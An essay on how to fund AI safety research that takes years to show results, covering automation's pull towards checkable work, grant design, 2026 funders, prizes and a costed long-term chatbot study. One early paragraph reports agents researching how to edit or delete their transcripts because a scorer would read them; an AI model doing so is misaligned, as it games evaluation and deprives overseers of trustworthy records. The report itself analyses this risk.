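AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could favour checkable tasks even without time pressure. Developers improve a model at a task by rewarding good attempts, which is much easier when a program can score them. The models then become especially good at research that a program can score, so that research takes less effort.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that a central difficulty in automating alignment research is judging the output. He expected this to be easier for experiments than for conceptual work, where people have no agreed way to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. If he is right, this difference in difficulty will grow as models improve, because better models produce more persuasive bad arguments.

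Evidence from 2026 fits his distinction. Anthropic's automated attacker beat or matched the best human entries in every comparison, on a task where success is easy to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their translation method to investigate a model with a deliberately planted flaw. These agents did better than agents without the method, and the researchers could grade them because they already knew what the flaw was. Cammarata's programme of studying neurons directly also relies on AI agents to run many experiments. There is no similar record for questions whose answers nobody knows.

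AI agents may also learn to please whoever checks their work. Henry quotes METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. An AI agent with the same habit would be most dangerous when doing research that is hard for people to check, which gives a careful manager another reason to assign it work that is easy to check.

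Automation gives even a patient public funder more reason to support quick projects. Suppose a study of chatbot users takes two years of waiting and six months of design and analysis. If AI does the design and analysis ten times faster, the study still takes more than 24 months, down from 30. A six-month project made up entirely of desk work and quick experiments might shrink to a few weeks. Moving money towards the second project could be sensible, since it now costs much less. This would distort the funder's choices only if the funder forgot that the slow study answers a question the quick one can't.

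Automation could also help with some slow research. A mathematical theory of the kind Christiano pursued may take people many years to develop, but a computer can check a finished proof in minutes, so the work is slow without being hard to verify. AI systems may speed it up greatly, although somebody still has to decide whether the theorem describes a real model.

This push would affect non-profits and governments as well as companies, but companies will probably feel it first because they can use their strongest models before anyone else. If a future comparison finds that companies have moved further towards quick work, the cause could therefore be better research tools, even if companies are just as patient as the other groups.

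## How can safety work that takes years to show results be paid for?

Budish and colleagues used their drug model to analyse three remedies for the bias against research that takes a long time to reach the market. Regulators could accept valid surrogate endpoints, which shorten the wait. Governments could subsidise slow projects, with larger subsidies for longer waits. They could also start a drug's protection from copying on the day it goes on sale, so that a long trial doesn't use up protected years.

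A perfect surrogate would do the most good, because it removes the bias and brings good products to people sooner. In AI safety, the equivalent is a quick test whose scores predict later harm, and almost nobody has validated one. Budish and colleagues add that an invalid surrogate can attract more research without improving patients' survival.

Protection from copying has the weakest counterpart in AI. It corrects only the bias that copying causes, so an impatient company would still favor work that pays off quickly. It could also do harm. Patients can still get a drug that only one company may sell, but if only one developer may use a safeguard, the users of every other model go without it.

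Subsidies carry over best, because a grant can pay for slow work regardless of why companies avoided it. Suppose a drug costs $500 million to develop, is certain to work and would earn a patient company $100 million a year until a 20-year patent expires. With the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, a three-year lag leaves profits worth about $1 billion, so the company goes ahead. An eighteen-year lag leaves only $77 million, so the company needs a subsidy of about $423 million. If the drug is worth $200 million a year to society, its total value after the longer lag is still around $1.6 billion, which makes the subsidy a good use of public money even allowing for the economic cost of raising taxes.

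In the model, the best subsidy is larger for projects with longer lags, for two reasons. Companies would do few slow projects without a subsidy, so little of the money goes to projects that didn't need it. And a slow project that still comes close to breaking even must be unusually valuable. But a funder that paid more for longer waits would also reward companies for delaying. Budish and colleagues suggest directing the money to early-stage disease and prevention instead. An AI funder could similarly reserve money for particular kinds of study, such as those that follow users for several years.

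### Do longer grants change what researchers do?

The best-known evidence comes from American biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similar scientists on federal grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Howard Hughes appoints people for five years without tying them to a project. Its first review is lenient, and if it doesn't renew an appointment, it phases the money out over two years. The usual NIH grant is shorter, pays for specified aims and ends abruptly if it isn't renewed.

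The study followed scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. Slate reports that the comparison group had won other prestigious early-career awards, including the Pew, Searle and Packard scholarships. The researchers used each scientist's earlier record to estimate their chance of a Howard Hughes appointment, then gave more weight to the unappointed scientists who most resembled appointees. They also compared each group's output before and after the appointments, which cancels out any fixed difference in talent.

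Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than this comparison predicted, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They moved into new topics more often. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. One would expect more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks.

The main doubt is that some of the appointees might have done better anyway, because Howard Hughes looks for scientists on the verge of something important, and its judges may notice promise that a publication record doesn't show. The appointment also brings money, freedom and prestige along with the extra years, so the study measures their combined effect. Prestige alone seems to matter little, since Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found in 2014 that papers published before an appointment gained only a small,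 brief boost in citations afterwards.

Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) explains why such terms might help. It presents a theory of how to pay people who can either use a familiar method or try a new one. Suppose a researcher has four years and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a one in four chance of succeeding every year, and otherwise it never succeeds. Using the familiar method throughout gives two successes on average. Trying the new one for a year, and going back if it fails, gives 2.125. Now suppose the funder ends the grant if the first year fails. The familiar method then gives 1.25 successes on average and the new one only 1, so a sensible researcher chooses the familiar method. Manso concludes that funders who want new ideas should tolerate early failure and reward later success. Azoulay likewise told MIT News that a researcher must believe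 that "short-term failure will not be punished".

A laboratory experiment by Ederer and Manso (2013) avoids the selection problem because it assigned pay schemes at random. Participants ran an imaginary lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Those who earned a share of the profits only from the last ten rounds explored more, and found the best strategy more often, than those who earned a share throughout. But participants saw results after every round, and Manso's researcher learns within a year whether the new method works. Tolerance of failure helps people take risks, but a five-year study of chatbot users needs a funder who will keep paying before there are any results to judge.

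Evidence on grant length alone is less encouraging. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied sizes and lengths. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. All these effects were small, and the academics would give up very little money for extra time. These are answers about hypothetical grants, but they suggest that a longer grant mostly changes who applies. A funder that wants slow work would have to ask for it, and then choose people who want to do it.

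### Where the money comes from in 2026

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which until recently was called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2026 figure is over half of what the main philanthropic funders expect to give this year, according to rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is second with about $350 million.

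Much of this money goes to organisations rather than single projects. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* describes a separate programme for building up the field, whose grants average about $300,000 and often last several years. An organisation with three years of funding can start a slow project without asking permission, though it will want some results by the third year.

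The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a newer funder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and expected to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. One of its four initial areas is the effect of AI on young people. Evidence about this risk builds up slowly, and the foundation wants independent research on it. But Zaremba also says the foundation chose its areas for near-term risk and immediate impact.

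Britain's government funds research through the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The project's official listing names Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among its backers. UK AISI reports total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and a first round of 60 projects chosen from more than 800 applications. The average is therefore at most £450,000 per project, and UK AISI gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Assessors judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. The actionability criterion could count against a study whose findings nobody can use for years, although the grantees include mathematicians and learning theorists, whose work may take a long time to matter.

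ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a research programme on mathematical guarantees that a system is safe. This research is close to the "safety by design" work that AI companies mostly neglect. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists both Safeguarded AI and a newer programme, Scaling Trust, as open. ARIA gives its programme directors unusual freedom to choose and drop projects, which suits uncertain research but also makes it easy to stop disappointing projects early.

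Ordinary public science agencies have the best record of funding research that takes years to show results. The US government has supported the Framingham Heart Study, which follows the health of residents of a Massachusetts town, since 1948. In 2020 the NIH committed $290 million over seven years to continue a study of brain development in nearly 12,000 children. But these agencies are also slow to award grants. If a review takes a year, the chatbot a researcher proposed to study may have changed by the time the grant is approved.

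*Focused research organisations* are a cross between a university laboratory and a start-up. Marblestone and colleagues described them in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (2022) as full-time teams that spend several years building one dataset, tool or method that would benefit a whole field. They suit work that is too big for a doctoral student and has no customer. The closest example in AI safety is Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution receives $108 million as a base, and up to $52 million more if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Neither condition requires it to show that its methods make AI safer. Resolution also counts finding out why alignment is hard as a worthwhile result, so it could honestly try and fail to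 solve alignment without breaking its promise.

Company grants are much smaller and shorter. Three OpenAI programmes aimed at outside researchers have time limits, and none goes beyond a year.

| Source of support | What it provides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes, for comparison | A scientist's salary and laboratory costs | Five years, renewable |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years |
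| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Over $70 million | Two years |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Two to twelve months |
| OpenAI's research credits | Free use of its models | Twelve months, with no extension |
| OpenAI's Safety Fellowship | Support for outside safety researchers | Just under five months |

OpenAI sets the terms for the credits and tells researchers to finish within the year. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes the fellowship as part of a wider trend, with Google placing student researchers on its teams for several months. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000, entirely in credits for its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can use credits to run experiments on models, but not to pay people to answer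 a survey.

### Do these funders want quick results too?

Coefficient Giving is a mixed case among funders of slow work. It has sped up its decisions, approving $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, but a quick decision can fund slow work. It is hurrying partly because it thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and one of its teams plans specifically for that. It also says most of its work would be worth doing even if powerful AI took longer, and its other teams hedge across different arrival dates. Resolution, its largest AI safety grantee, wants to do alignment theory with "tight" feedback, and argues that theory gives it more ways to check its answers than experiments aimed at raising a score.

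Company programmes plainly favour work that shows results quickly. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million in total, and up to $1 million a project, to study how AI affects 13- to 17-year-olds. The company may favour projects that can inform "near- or medium-term" policy. It planned to notify winners by 13 November and wants a progress report, with early findings where appropriate, in the first quarter of 2027. These terms don't forbid a long study, but a team that has only just obtained ethical approval and parents' consent will have little to report by March. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the remaining money in the AI Safety Fund, which large AI companies helped to set up, goes to narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks.

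There is plenty of demand for more funding. In 2025, OpenAI offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000, up to $2 million in total, for research on AI and mental health. It received more than 1,000 applications (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025), but the budget would cover only 20 grants of the maximum size. Since $100,000 might pay one researcher for a year, these grants are too small to follow many people for long.

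Philanthropic money is also vulnerable to a fall in the value of AI companies, a weakness that matters more for slow work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked a possible $40 billion a year of new giving to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed, but much of the expected money still depends on AI companies' share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that some established donors are heavily invested in AI too. One person he consulted relayed an estimate from Anthropic's Claude that such a crash had a 10 percent chance, but would have guessed higher.

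Another of Chen's commenters suggests that this may be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That seems right for emergency work on the next model but wrong for slow studies, which are more valuable if powerful AI is further off, because they would then finish in time to be useful. A five-year study funded annually could lose its funding just when it was most worthwhile. Donors can avoid this by setting aside the whole sum at the start.

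### Paying for results

A funder can also pay only for success. A prize goes to whoever reaches a stated goal. An *advance market commitment* is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, or isn't available in quantity, at an agreed price if it meets agreed standards. The best-known one began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. The promise gave manufacturers a reason to build capacity, and the sponsors would have kept their money if no suitable vaccine had appeared. But suitable vaccines were already in late development, so the scheme is better evidence about how to expand production than about how to pay for long research.

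Both methods need an outcome that a judge can verify. Health authorities can test whether a vaccine produces an immune response. No judge could say today whether a method will control an AI system that nobody has built, and a prize for the best score on a substitute test would have the same problems as other surrogate measures. Prizes work better for finding planted flaws in models, attacking safeguards or proving mathematical results, because a judge can check these quickly.

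Economists have looked for ways to set the reward when nobody knows what an invention is worth. Budish and colleagues mention two proposals. Kremer (1998) proposed that a government buy patents at prices based on an auction. Weyl and Tirole (2012) argued for letting inventors keep some power over prices, because sales reveal how much buyers value the product. Neither idea helps much with harms that take years to appear, because bidders and customers can't see the safety they would have to value.

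Prizes are also an expensive way to fund slow work when companies discount the future heavily. Take a project that costs $10 million now and has a one in five chance of success. If it takes a year, a company with the earlier discount factor of 0.855 will attempt it for a prize of about $58 million. If it takes eight years, the prize must be about $175 million. Discounted at society's rate, the expected cost of that prize to the sponsor is $23 million in today's money, compared with $10 million for a grant. The sponsor pays extra for the company to bear the risk, and more still because the company discounts the future more heavily than society does.

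A purchase promise tied to a slow trial might work better. A group of school authorities could commit to buying an AI tutor if a two-year randomised trial finds that pupils learn more and become no lonelier. The result would take years, but any competent statistician could verify it. The authorities would have to accept the version that passed the trial or decide in advance how much the developer may change it, which would be hard to agree on with a company that updates its models every few months.

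### Making slow evidence cheaper

Companies hold records that would save outside researchers a lot of money. Usage records show how long people spend with a chatbot, whereas surveys rely on memory. Old records can also save time, because researchers could begin with people who have already used a chatbot for three years. Those users would be self-selected, however.

OpenAI (2026) gives selected economists access to some usage data through its Economic Research Exchange. The researchers sign confidentiality agreements and never see conversations, which protects users. They control the design and analysis but must coordinate publication through OpenAI's review process. That review may be a reasonable way to prevent leaks of private details, but it is less reassuring when a study might find harm. Even the "medium-term" projects last at most a year. A newer commitment has better terms. In November,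 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* describes the pledge as support for shared measurement tools. Teams in the network keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

Laws can require companies to share records they won't share voluntarily. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, but it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as one of those services. Researchers can also ask ChatGPT users to download their own history and donate it, which doesn't require the company's consent.

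Data from many sources also has to be preserved. The OpenAI Foundation has accepted this argument in medicine. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for creating and preserving scientific datasets, because there may be no single institution with enough reason to pay for them. The same reasoning applies to a long record of how people's lives change as they use AI.

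Regulators could go further and make companies pay for follow-up after a release, as the FDA does with accelerated approval. The record of late confirmatory trials suggests that a promise alone won't be enough. One alternative is a refundable deposit. Suppose a five-year study costs a company $5 million at the start of each year, and the company must first deposit $30 million. If the regulator returns it all at the end, an impatient company values that refund at only $13.7 million in today's terms, while the study would cost it $18.7 million, so it would rather lose the deposit. If the regulator instead returns $6 million after each completed year, the company carries on, because each year it can spend $5 million to get a refund it values at $5.1 million. The margin is thin, and a real scheme would need a bigger deposit, but frequent refunds work better than a single refund at the end.

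### Who loses if the work fails?

These arrangements place the risk on different people, and they would cope differently with powerful AI arriving halfway through.

| Way of paying | Who loses if the work fails | If powerful AI arrives before the results |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grant | The donor | The donor can redirect unspent money and keep any partial results |
| Government grant | Taxpayers | Much the same, but agencies usually change course more slowly |
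| Focused research organisation | Its funder, and staff who gave up other careers | The team can turn to urgent work, since it has people and equipment in place |
| Company grant | The company, which loses a small sum | The company may lose interest in a study of an old product |
| Prize or advance commitment | Researchers and their investors | The sponsor pays nothing, and researchers lose what they spent |
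| Follow-up duty | The company, which pays whatever the study finds | The study continues only if the duty also covers later products |

Someone who thinks powerful AI is close should therefore be especially wary of prizes for slow work. Few researchers would accept both the ordinary risk of failure and the risk that powerful AI arrives before they finish.

### A five-year study of heavy chatbot users

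Suppose a university wants to know how years of heavy chatbot use affect people. It recruits 5,000 adults, half who use a chatbot for at least an hour a day and half who rarely use one. It surveys them four times a year and interviews them once. It keeps 90% of the remaining participants each year, far more than year-long studies of chatbot users have managed so far. All the costs below are assumptions.

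| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys, interviews and staying in touch | $400 a year for each person still taking part | $8.2 million |
| Recruitment | $100 a person | $0.5 million |
| Staff | 12 people at $150,000 a year for six years | $10.8 million |
| Secure data, ethics review and computing | $500,000 a year for six years | $3.0 million |
| Help with cutting down | $600 each for half the heavy users | $0.8 million |
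| Reserve | 15 percent | $3.5 million |

The total is about $27 million, or roughly $1,300 per person-year. The NIH's study of children costs about $3,500 per person-year, but that includes brain scans, so the lower estimate is at least plausible.

About 2,950 people would finish, enough to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference between heavy and light users, a tenth of a standard deviation. If the study kept only six in ten people each year, fewer than 400 would finish, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect would nearly triple. Money for keeping people in the study therefore matters more than money for recruiting more people.

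A difference still wouldn't show that the chatbot caused it, so the budget includes help with cutting down, which the researchers offer to a random half of the heavy users. Comparing the two halves is fair but has little statistical power. If the offer leads only a third of people to cut down, doing so would have to change their outcomes by about 0.44 standard deviations for the study to detect the effect reliably. A company could provide a stronger test, if it agreed to, by randomly delaying a new feature for some of its users.

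This example assumes that a philanthropic donor pays for the study. It would cost less than 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year, but more than five times OpenAI's whole budget for research on teenagers. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford it and has an interest in the subject, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a result in the company's favour would be hard to believe. If the 4 percent that Kirk and colleagues found holds nationally, some two million adults in Britain alone may use AI for companionship every day. The study would cost about $12 for each of them.

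The donor puts all the money into an account at the start. If the grant were instead renewed yearly, with a 10 percent chance each year that the donor withdraws, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five later payments arrive. In return, the university promises things it can control. It will keep at least 85 percent of participants each year, publish its analysis plan beforehand and release results annually, whatever they are. The donor can stop the funding if the university misses these targets, but not because the second year's results are dull.

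The study's chance of finishing before powerful AI arrives depends on the forecast. If powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year, the figure used earlier, the study has a 26 percent chance of completing its six years first, but a 72 percent chance of reaching its first annual comparison, after 18 months. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, the study has a 74 percent chance of completing all six years. Annual comparisons make the donor more likely to get usable results before powerful AI arrives, as long as the statisticians allow for looking at the data several times.

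The study would also be useful if powerful AI arrived in its third year. The researchers would have three years of records on several thousand people from before the change, and could follow the same people afterwards. Nobody could collect those records later, so a donor who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to start the study early, even though it may never finish as planned.
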